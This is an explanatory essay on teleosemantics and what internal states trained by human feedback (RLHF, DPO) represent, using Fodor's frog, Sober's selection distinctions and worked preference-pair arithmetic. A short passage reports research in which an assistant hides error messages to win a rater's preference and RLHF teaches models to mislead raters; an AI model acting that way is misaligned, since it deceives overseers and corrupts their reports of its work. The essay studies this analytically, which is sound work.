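# What do internal states shaped by human feedback represent: truth, approval or surface cues?

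## How could human feedback give a model's internal states a function?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes one thing represent another. On these theories, an internal state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it usually gets that function from a history of natural selection or learning. Philosophers developed the idea from the 1980s onwards to explain representation in animals and people. More recently, some have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because training also gives these models a history in which some internal patterns are strengthened and others weakened. In part of that training, people compare a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to produce more of the kind they preferred. If these ratings can give an internal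 state a function, they can also make it represent something, but it is an open question whether it would represent the truth, the raters' approval, or a feature of the text that happens to please them.

### Content, error and function

The content of a state is what it represents, which determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. For example, the beliefs that today is sunny and that today is hot have different contents, so on a sunny, cold day the first is true and the second is false.

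An account of content has to allow for misrepresentation, where a state occurs even though what it represents is not the case. A simple causal account, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails to do this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and forms a belief of a kind that cats usually cause. The belief seems mistaken. But because the fox caused it, the simple causal account implies that the belief was about cats-or-small-foxes all along, and so was true. The same reasoning would make every other apparent error correct.

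Teleosemantics takes its remedy from biology. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a sound, but only pumping is its function. The dominant explanation is historical. Past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, not by making a sound, so pumping is part of the reason hearts still exist. An effect that explains in this way why selection or learning kept a trait is the trait's selected-effects function. Because this function depends on the past, a trait can have a function that it currently can't perform. For example, a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, so it counts as failing when it doesn't pump.

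If a state's function is what it was selected to do, the state can also misrepresent. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that fire in response to edges. Evolution kept these neurons because their firing correlated with real edges in the scene, so their function is to detect edges. A neuron that fires when there is no edge is malfunctioning, and so misrepresents the scene.

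Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, describes a representation as standing between a mechanism that generates it, the producer, and one that uses it, the consumer. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the beaver is the producer of the signal and the neighbours that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer may be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system, as when a frog spots something small and moving and shoots out its tongue. In a language model, earlier layers could produce a state that later layers consume. Theorists disagree about whether the producer or the consumer matters more in determining what a representation means. Millikan starts from what the consumer needs, while Karen Neander starts from what the producer responds to.

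### What human feedback training does

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After pretraining, its internal states carry much information about grammar, topic and the things people write about. Developers then usually train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Training on human feedback comes after that and changes these existing states.

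The training data consists of preference pairs. For each pair, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Here, x is the prompt, A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

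P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the rater's choice; if A's score is 2 higher, its chance is about 88 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log P over all the pairs, which penalises it most where it gives a low probability to the answer the rater chose.

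Next, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, and π₀ for those of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first have drifted from the second: it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers that the model now writes. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, the model could wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective also has an exact best solution, which is instructive:

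π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, so an answer the starting model would never give still has probability zero.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model. Turning the last formula around, the reward of an answer equals β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a quantity that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That quantity cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that depends on the language model alone:

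loss = −log σ(β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of A's probability to B's rises above its starting value.

The rater's choice determines which answer is called A in these formulas, but the formulas have no term for truth or for what the rater believed. This training can therefore teach a model about accuracy only through the rater's choice.

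### What an internal state is

As a model reads or writes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) distinguish these temporary numbers, which depend on the text being processed, from the weights, which are lasting numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. An internal state here means a pattern in the activations. The simplest kind is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. Multiplying each number by the corresponding activation and adding the results gives the strength of the state at that moment.

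Researchers look for such states with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. They then edit the activations to check whether the model uses what the probe found. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes classified squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and when the researchers altered the corresponding activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The experiment used no human ratings, so it is evidence only that pretraining can produce states that carry information and affect the model's predictions.

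Human feedback does not edit activations directly. It changes weights, and thereby changes which texts bring a state about and how much the later layers make of it. A toy calculation shows how. Suppose that the score behind an answer's probability contains a term w × s(y), where s(y) is the strength of the state while the model writes answer y, and w is the weight with which later layers pass it on. One step of DPO on a single pair then changes w by

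Δw = η × β × σ(−m) × (s(A) − s(B))

where η is the size of the learning step and m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, the model's present lead for A. A state that was stronger during the preferred answer gains influence over what the model writes. One that was stronger during the rejected answer loses influence, and one that was equally strong in both stays as it was. A real network has billions of weights, and the state itself shifts as they change, but the principle carries over: influence goes to whatever differs between the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected.

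### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that post-training, the usual name for everything developers do to a model after pretraining, can give the model's states functions that reach beyond language. They posted their paper in April 2023, reworked the argument in a 2025 revision and published it in a journal in February 2026. In its published form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about the world. The state must carry information about the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

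1. A language model's internal states carry information about things outside text.
2. Human feedback training selects among those states, strengthening the ones that make preferred answers more probable.
3. Where raters prefer accurate answers, some states help to produce preferred answers because they carry information about the relevant facts.
4. If selection keeps a state because it carries certain information, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state represents what the information is about.
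5. So some internal states of a model with this history represent the world, and they misrepresent it when they occur and the facts are otherwise.

The claim about information may seem the most doubtful, since a text-only model has had contact only with text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the people who wrote the text had contact with the world. A model gets its information through a chain of testimony, as most people do on most subjects. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. The step from selection to function simply applies the selected-effects theory to information. That leaves the link between raters' preferences and the facts, which the two philosophers illustrate with an example.

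Judges might rank the responses of a pretrained, instruction-following model solely by which contains more truthful information and fewer falsehoods. If developers then apply DPO to the rankings, accurate answers become more probable and inaccurate ones less so. The model still produces one token after another, and Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that this "proximate" function involves nothing outside language. But training strengthened some of the model's states because they helped it meet a standard of accuracy, and whether an answer meets that standard depends on the world. Even a chatbot that sometimes invents facts can have states with content about the world, and that content makes its inventions errors. The claim applies only to subjects on which the ratings gave weight to accuracy.

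A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière shows how much their argument depends on history. An untrained model's random starting weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot, so it would answer every question exactly as the chatbot does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would represent nothing, because no fact about its past would make any of its outputs a success or a failure. In a variation, pretraining alone produces the chatbot's exact weights. The model's states then have whatever content pretraining can supply, but lack the content that the chatbot's states got from ratings. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the selected-effects theory. Everyone who holds that theory faces the same problem, since it also implies that the states of an atom-for-atom copy of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would represent nothing.

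The example of the judges is more open to objection. It stipulates that accuracy alone drives the rankings, and so assumes that whatever the judges take to be accurate is accurate. The DPO loss uses only their labels, with no separate check on accuracy. With ordinary raters, the claim that preferences track facts is an empirical one about why particular answers won, and it could be false of a given state even if the rest of the argument is sound. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the wider philosophical worry about determinate content as misguided.

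Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, raised a different objection to the 2023 version. Grindrod argues that models get their impressive abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal addition, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since simple organisms have states with content and a complicated machine might do remarkable things without any.

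That reply seems right, and biology offers some support for it. Penguins' forelimbs descend from wings but are no longer for flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, because of cases like this, some theorists hold that recent selection determines a trait's function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes the point with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children took to it. Ratings could likewise give a new function to a structure that pretraining built, but they must help maintain it. If a state is equally strong on average in preferred and rejected answers, then under the toy formula above, ratings neither increase nor decrease its influence, so they don't help explain that influence.

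### Does training count as selection?

The argument so far assumes that adjusting weights is a kind of selection. This is far from obvious on the traditional selected-effects theory, in which selection works on things that reproduce and form lineages, as hearts do. A direction in a network's activations has no offspring, and an ordinary training run adjusts the weights of a single network.

The philosopher of biology Justin Garson thinks it is arbitrary to require that a trait be reproduced before it can have a function. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), he points to synapses, the connections between neurons, which do not copy themselves. Some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson holds that this is enough to give them new functions. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or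 its differential retention within a population. Philosophers accepted the traditional theory, which requires reproduction, because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. The argument for the generalised theory is that it does all three as well. It also covers learning by trial and error, as when a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a softer one and the piercing cry becomes a habit.

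If retention is enough, though, far too many things will have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) limits the theory to populations whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks on a beach hardly do that, but the states of a language model plausibly do, because they compete for influence. In the toy formula, the factor σ(−m) shrinks as the model's lead for the preferred answer grows, so once one state steers the model towards the answers people like, little pressure remains to strengthen a second state that would do the same job. However, Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions and does not promise that it will cover artefacts.

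Training also differs from evolution in where the variation comes from. Mutations are random, while training computes which change would reduce the loss and makes that change. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial disanalogy but argue that it is harmless, because either process yields a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which treats this kind of training as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, answers the same objection by comparing training to selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder picks among puppies that already exist, whereas DPO computes its adjustment from a fixed set of answers without trying anything out. RLHF is closer to the baby and the cry, since the model produces an answer, a reward follows, and the tendency to produce such answers grows or shrinks.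 But a selected-effects function requires that the effect explain why the trait was kept, not that the variation be random. In the toy formula, a state's influence grows because the state was stronger when the model wrote the answer people preferred.

The biological account needs one adjustment to fit models. Activations vanish when the model finishes its text, so training retains only the weights, which dispose the model to produce a state and use it in a certain way. A state that arises on a prompt nobody has typed before would have to inherit its function from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan already allows for this in animals, whose brains constantly produce new states.

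Nicholas Shea's version of the theory avoids the dispute over copying. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea's conditions for success depend on whatever factors helped to stabilise a system's dispositions in the past. Both natural selection and learning can stabilise dispositions, so a trained network qualifies whether or not its weights count as having descendants.

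Some critics think this approach misses the point. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining creatures without language, whose history tied their states to feeding and fleeing. A language model's history tied its states to linguistic adequacy, and any connection that history has to the world came from human raters. This description of the history is fair, but it doesn't necessarily rule out functions, since minds also take part in other kinds of selection. Garson counts some sexual selection as involving cognition, and the resulting traits have real functions, which depend on what happened in the past and not on what anyone now thinks of them. Raters could be part of a model's selecting environment in the way that choosy mates are part of a bird's. Their involvement does mean that the facts reached the model only through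 someone's verdict on an answer.

In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best account of content in neural networks may be substantially different from a theory made for animals, and that the contents may not match human concepts at all. They add that any replacement would still have to distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how a state can be wrong.

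## Why is it unclear what the frog's state is about?

Selection can give an internal state a function without making it clear what that function is. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and their usual example is a frog catching a fly. Some state inside the frog makes it flick its tongue when it sees a fly, and frogs have that state because it helped their ancestors to eat. The state could equally represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving.

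### What the frog's eye responds to

In the neurophysiology paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded electrical signals from the fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. They chose the frog partly because its eyes don't move to follow prey. A frog chooses its food by size and movement alone. It will starve surrounded by food that keeps still, but it will leap at dangled meat, or at anything else of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm.

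Earlier researchers had mostly tested such fibres with spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to use things a frog might eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes. They placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the frog's eye. Small magnets held objects to its inner surface, and the researchers moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside.

They found four main groups of fibres, which responded to sharp edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. Philosophers are interested in the fibres for convex shapes. Each of these fired when a dark object no more than 3 degrees wide entered its part of the visual field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. Jerky movement produced a stronger response than smooth movement. Straight edges had no effect, so a large dark square produced a good response only if it entered corner first. Changing the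 general lighting also had no effect.

In one demonstration, the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog's eye, and the fibre did not fire. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre stopped firing.

Lettvin and colleagues said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. But their rule was to name a fibre after the quality in the stimulus that excites it most, and by that rule these fibres detect small, dark, moving shapes. Their paper therefore gives two descriptions of what the fibres detect.

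Philosophers write about a simplified frog. The frogs in the experiment lay still on a cork platform under a damp cloth and didn't snap at anything. Cells deeper in the visual part of the brain behaved nothing like the fibres, so the recordings don't identify the state that triggers the tongue. Philosophers assume there is such a state and ask what it represents. Their question would be much the same wherever in the frog's brain the state is.

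### What would count as a mistake

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out the usual candidates. The state might represent a fly, frog food (anything that nourishes a frog), or a small, dark, moving thing. It might even represent something inside the frog, the pattern of light on its retina. Most people would deny that it represents air-gun pellets, although a pellet could cause it.

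Whether the frog is mistaken in a given case depends on which candidate is right. Three cases help to tell the candidates apart: the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolling past, at an edible beetle that looks just like a fly to it, or at a dark dot moving across a screen.

| If the state represents… | Lead pellet | Edible beetle | Dot on a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
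| frog food | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| a small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | mistaken |
| a pattern on the retina | correct | correct | correct |

The frog responds the same way to food and to a lead pellet. Swallowing the lead harms the frog, but that doesn't show that its state was false, since an accurate belief can also lead to harm. If the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog represented the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food. If the state represents food, the frog misrepresented the pellet. Teleosemantics is meant to explain how a state can be wrong, so it needs a way to choose between these interpretations.

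### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor believed that mental states have content but doubted that evolution could explain which content they have. In 1990 he used the frog to attack teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the unrealistic assumption, for the sake of argument, that every fly in the frog's environment was a small, dark, moving thing and vice versa.

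1. Frogs have the state that triggers snapping because ancestors with that state caught flies, ate better and left more descendants.
2. Where those ancestors lived, the flies and the small, dark, moving things were the same objects.
3. So a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have caught exactly the same meals.
4. Selection depends on how well frogs eat and reproduce, so it would have favoured both frogs equally.
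5. The history of selection therefore doesn't determine whether the state represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

In a later paper, *Against Darwinism*, Fodor traces the problem to a point of logic. If a process selects a mechanism that catches flies, and the flies are the black dots in the neighbourhood, then it has also selected a mechanism that catches black dots, however anyone describes the catch. But what someone believes does depend on the description. A person can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, although these are the same planet. Content also depends on the description, because representing something as a fly differs from representing it as a dot. Fodor concludes that a process that doesn't depend on descriptions can't explain a state that does.

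A defender of teleosemantics might answer that frogs' snapping was selected *for* catching flies rather than dots. Fodor accepts that such claims can be true when there is a breeder. In his example, Granny grows zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots, but Granny is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions that could support the distinction. Fodor thought the only alternative was laws about which traits selection favours, and he argued that there are no such laws.

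*Darwin and Disjunction* (Shapiro, 1992) disputes Fodor's claim that teleology "doesn't lead to univocal assignments of intentional content." Biologists who study foraging explain an animal's behavior as the solution to a problem it faces. Shapiro argues that a representation solves a problem only under certain descriptions, so evolutionary explanations are sensitive to descriptions after all. This is a reasonable account of how biologists work, but it would settle the frog's case only if the state solved a single problem. A frog needs to get enough energy and to pick out a moving speck against the grass. The first problem suggests that the state represents food, while the second suggests that it represents a small moving thing.

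### Selection of and selection for

A better answer to Fodor uses a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984 and restated in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter, on average, than individuals without it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

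Sober's example, reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), is his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are black. So there is selection of both small balls and black balls, but selection only for being small, because a ball's colour doesn't help it through a hole.

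The toy has no intentions, yet there is a fact about which property it selects for. Fodor conceded this and attributed it to how the toy's mechanism works. Sober replies that nature has mechanisms too. Otherwise, biologists could never be right to say that farm pests underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT, however good their experiments were. Sober seems to be right. "Selected for" is sensitive to descriptions because causation is, and causation doesn't require anyone to have intentions. A ball fell because it was small, not because it was black, even if every small ball was black.

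The distinction rules out some candidates. Suppose that all the flies in a marsh hatched on its north bank. Catching things from the north bank would then have coincided with eating well, but where a fly hatched did nothing to feed the frog, so there was no selection for catching things from there. "Fly" itself may be ruled out for a similar reason. A beetle that looked the same and was just as nourishing would have served the frog as well, which suggests that being a fly was not itself what helped the frog. Some theorists still defend "fly", arguing that belonging to one natural kind explains why the looks and the nourishment go together.

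There are still two candidates for what the frog's state is about, because both properties had effects. Being small, dark and moving caused the frog to snap, and being nutritious caused the meal to benefit the frog. In the toy, only size affects where a ball ends up. The frog case has a second level of sorting, because the frog's eye sorts passing objects by how they look and natural selection sorts frogs by how well they eat.

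The same thing happens with traits that represent nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. This increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground. The summer pasture there was richer, so they became healthier and left more young. Each of these effects helped the altered haemoglobin to spread, so there was selection for all of them. The example doesn't depend on Fodor's unrealistic assumption. Even if half the small, dark, moving things in the pond had been inedible, the frog's state would still have spread through a process that needed both the look of the prey and its food value.

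### Three different problems

Philosophers often call all of these difficulties "indeterminacy" or "the disjunction problem", but there are at least three of them, and solving one doesn't necessarily solve the others.

The distality problem is about how near or far the represented thing is. Fred Dretske illustrated it in 1986 with bacteria that live in the sea and do best without oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north. In northern waters the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow it swim down towards mud that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up instead and die. Whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation depends on the magnetosomes' function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is. If their function is to indicate the direction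 of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly, because the bar magnet changed the field. Selection for finding the mud was also selection for following the field, since that is how the bacteria found the mud.

A second sense wouldn't solve the problem for the bacteria. If they could also find the mud by detecting dimming light, their state could still represent something nearby: that either the field points this way or the light is dimming. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing.

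The distality problem also arises for the frog. Light travels from the fly to the eye, forms an image on the retina and sets off signals in the nerve, and the frog gets its meal by responding to each of these. The recordings don't even show whether "small" describes the object or its image. Lettvin and colleagues showed the frog objects on the hemisphere, about seven inches from its eye, and gave their sizes in degrees. At that distance 1 degree is about 3 millimetres, but at twice the distance an object of 6 millimetres would look just as big. Because every object was equally far away, a fibre sensitive to real size would have behaved like one sensitive to image size. A theory of content also has to explain why a person looking at a chair across the room represents a solid object to sit on rather than the light it reflects.

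Even if a theory explains why the frog's state represents something out in the pond, it still has to explain which of that thing's properties the state represents. The fly, the food and the small, dark, moving thing are one object in one place, so a rule about distance can't distinguish them. Sober's distinction reduces this second problem but doesn't eliminate it. The problem also arises for the bacteria, because their oxygen-free mud may well be cold and dark too.

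Finally, the content might be a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The simple causal account had this problem with Joan, whose belief about a cat turned into a belief about cats-or-small-foxes. Teleosemantics does better here. A pellet may have set off the state in some ancestral frog, but, as Bergman points out, pellets presumably never contributed to the success of the mechanism, so the history supports "fly or pellet" no more than it supports "fly". Lists whose members all fed frogs are harder to exclude. If the ancestors lived on flies, moths and beetles, their history fits "fly or moth or beetle" as well as it fits "food". The two contents differ for an edible cricket, which the frog would represent correctly if the content is "food" and incorrectly if it is "fly or moth or beetle".

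### Would a complete history settle it?

Sober points out that Fodor claimed there is no fact for better evidence to reveal, whereas critics of evolutionary explanations often say that the evidence is too thin. On Fodor's view, even watching frogs evolve would not settle what the frog's state is about. Sober's distinction restores the facts about what caused what, but even all of those facts seem to leave open whether the state is about food or about small, dark, moving things.

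Suppose we had a complete record of 1,000 snaps by ancestral frogs, all at small, dark, moving things, 900 of which were edible. If the frog's state represented small, dark, moving things, it was correct every time, and a correct state was worth nine-tenths of a meal on average. If it represented food, it was correct only 900 times, but each correct state was worth a whole meal. Bergman credits Manolo Martínez with the general point that one content makes the state more likely to be true, while the other makes a true state more valuable to the animal. Even a complete record gives no reason to care more about reliability than about value, or the other way round.

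Knowing what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't settle what the state is about either. Fodor suggests that a claim about what frogs were selected for depends on such facts. If frogs were selected for snapping at flies, then frogs that snapped at the same black dots would not have prospered in a world where most of the dots were pellets. That seems true, and it supports the idea that the state is about something edible. But if the edible insects had all been large and pale, or had never moved, frogs with the same eyes would have starved as well. By the same reasoning, that supports the idea that the state is about something small, dark and moving.

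Even a complete explanation of why frogs have this state mentions both how prey looks and what it does for a frog, and nothing in the explanation marks one of them as the content. A theory that assigns a single content has to add a principle for choosing between them. Millikan's principle leads to frog food, because the mechanism that uses the state can feed the frog only if food is there. Neander's leads to something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can respond to.

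## What could a state shaped by ratings be about?

A frog's food and the small, dark, moving thing it snaps at are the same object, which is there before the frog does anything. The things a language model's state might represent lie at different points among the state's causes and effects. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a state inside the model makes it answer "Canberra" rather than "Sydney". The fact that Canberra is the capital came before the state and helped to cause it, while a rater's approval of the answer comes afterwards, as one of the state's effects.

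### From the facts to the state

The chain of causes leading to the state begins with the fact that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra. People who know this write it in encyclopaedias, news reports and school essays, and pretraining on their writing adjusts the model's weights. When someone types the question, the model uses those weights to process its tokens, which produces the state. The model also takes in each token it has just written, so a state can depend on both the question and the answer so far. It can therefore depend on surface cues, which are features of the text, such as length or a confident tone, that go with high ratings whether or not the answer is true.

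Coelho Mollo and Millière think this chain can carry information about the world, though they accept that models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on human go-betweens. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), however, argues that models have access to truths only through the people who supply the text and the ratings, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

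People write what they believe, and some believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pretraining text therefore carries information about people's mistakes as well as about Australia. After pretraining, a model could have one state that tracks what the capital is and another that tracks what people usually think it is.

### From the state to the rating

The state's effects begin when it makes "Canberra" more probable and the model writes it. A rater reads this answer and another, judges which is true, and chooses one. That choice then changes the weights, either directly or through a reward model's score. The change comes too late to affect the original state, but it affects whether similar states arise later. Similarly, a frog's meal helps explain why its descendants snap, but not why the frog snapped to catch that meal.

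The facts are part of this second chain too, because the rater may already know the capital or look it up. Without such independent knowledge, ratings could not favour a true answer over an equally plausible false one. But the facts can affect the choice only through what the rater believes.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, made this precise for raters who see only part of what a system did. In their model, a rater forms a belief about what really happened and chooses according to the value to be expected if that belief is right. For a rater who cares only about truth, an answer's expected value is simply the rater's confidence that it is true, so their formula becomes

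P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (c(A) − c(B)))

where c(y) is the rater's confidence in answer y, from 0 to 1, and k is how closely choices follow confidence. If k is 10 and a rater is 80 per cent confident in "Sydney" and 20 per cent confident in "Canberra", the rater chooses "Sydney" 99.8 per cent of the time. Which city is the capital doesn't appear in the formula.

Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to the rater, which is what is actually best if the rater sees everything. In their example, an assistant tries to install some software and can hide the error messages. Two attempts fail, the assistant hides the error in only one, and the rater prefers that one. Consistent with this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found in experiments on real raters that training increased approval but not necessarily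 correctness.

### What carries over from the frog

The comparison with the frog is close in some respects. A confident tone is like the look of the prey, since the system can detect it directly and it usually accompanies a reward. Approval is like nourishment, since it determines which dispositions last. The same history of success involves both tone and approval, so describing that history as selection does not show which of the two a state represents.

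It is harder to say whether such a state could be about truth. Being nourishing is a property of the fly, and it benefits the frog directly. A frog that swallows pellets instead goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks about pellets. Truth is a relation between an answer and the world, and it strengthens a model's disposition to give that answer only if a rater recognises that the answer is true. Cojocariu's objection that models depend on raters for their connection to the world rests on this contrast.

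The frog's case also has no counterpart to the rater's beliefs, since a frog's meal can be poisonous but has no beliefs that could be wrong. A rater who prefers "Sydney" because they think it is the capital of Australia is trying to pick the true answer, and would choose differently after checking an atlas. Their rating is therefore a mistake by their own standards.

A state could represent approval even though approval comes later. It can be about the future, as a forecast is. It could also be about a property the answer already has, that of being the sort of answer raters approve of, just as a fly is nourishing before any frog has eaten it. Since the approval hasn't happened yet, a state that tracks it must get its information from earlier text.

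The model's case is also easier to study than the frog's, because truth and approval sometimes diverge in training data, whereas Fodor's argument about the frog assumed that flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided. The divergence is clearest in misled-rater pairs, where the rater prefers the false answer because they believe it.

### A thousand preference pairs

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, each pair has one true and one false answer, and raters always prefer the answer they believe. They believe the true answer in 900 pairs and the false one in the other 100, the misled-rater pairs. One answer in each pair has a more confident tone than the other, and raters prefer it in 80 per cent of each group (720 of the 900 and 80 of the 100).

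Suppose a reward model has to predict these choices from a single state that is stronger for one answer than for the other. The state is stronger for the preferred answer in 900 pairs if it tracks truth, in all 1,000 if it tracks rater belief, and in 800 if it tracks tone.

If a state matches a share q of the labels, the reward model does best to give the answer it favours a probability of q every time, by keeping the two scores log(q/(1 − q)) apart. The average training loss is then

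−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and guessing at random gives a loss of 0.693. The best gap between the scores is 2.20 for truth, with a loss of about 0.325, and 1.39 for tone, with a loss of 0.500. For belief, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap widens, and is already 0.007 at a gap of 5.

Belief predicts the labels best, but training would strengthen all three states. Under the toy formula for DPO, the first step changes a state's influence in proportion to the share of pairs in which it was stronger in the preferred answer, minus the share in which it was stronger in the rejected one. That difference is 1.0 for belief, 0.8 for truth and 0.6 for tone. If training continued indefinitely on these pairs, belief would keep gaining influence after the other two had levelled off, because the largest remaining corrections would come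 from pairs in which truth or tone was stronger in the rejected answer. After a shorter run, all three would have some influence, and each would have helped the model produce preferred answers.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a state that tracks rater belief. If it doesn't, truth and tone together can partly substitute for it. Raters prefer the true answer 97 per cent of the time in the 740 pairs where it is also the more confident one, but only 69 per cent of the time in the other 260. Using both truth and tone reduces the loss from 0.325 to 0.252. The reward model would still score the true answer higher in every pair, but by a smaller margin when the false one sounded more confident.

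Tone is probably one of the things that mislead raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people noticed fewer errors when an explanation had a confident tone, although the tone did not change how much they agreed with it or trusted it. A confident tone can therefore win approval by changing what raters believe, not only because they like how it sounds.

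### Misled raters and careless raters

The result depends on why raters chose the 100 false answers. Suppose instead that they believed the true answer in all 1,000 pairs but pressed the wrong button in 100 of them, at random. Truth and belief then agree in every pair, so each matches 900 labels, and a state that tracks either one can reach a loss of 0.325. No state can do better on new pairs, because nothing about the answers predicts a slip. If the confident answer is the true one in 800 pairs, tone matches 720 of the 900 intended choices but only 20 of the 100 slips. Adding tone to truth no longer helps, because a slip is equally likely whatever the tone.

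Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for errors caused by a rater's condition at the time, such as prolonged strain. They describe the reward model as fitting an average of the choices that raters would make in different conditions. If the effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act as noise, and collecting more labels reduces their influence. But if strain consistently pushes choices in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias, and the reward model can learn it. They propose this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have not shown that strain biases real ratings, but the reasoning applies just as well to false beliefs.

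For example, if nine careless raters judge the same pair and each has a 10 per cent chance of slipping, a majority will choose the false answer less than once in a thousand times. But if all nine think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a majority vote won't correct the mistake.

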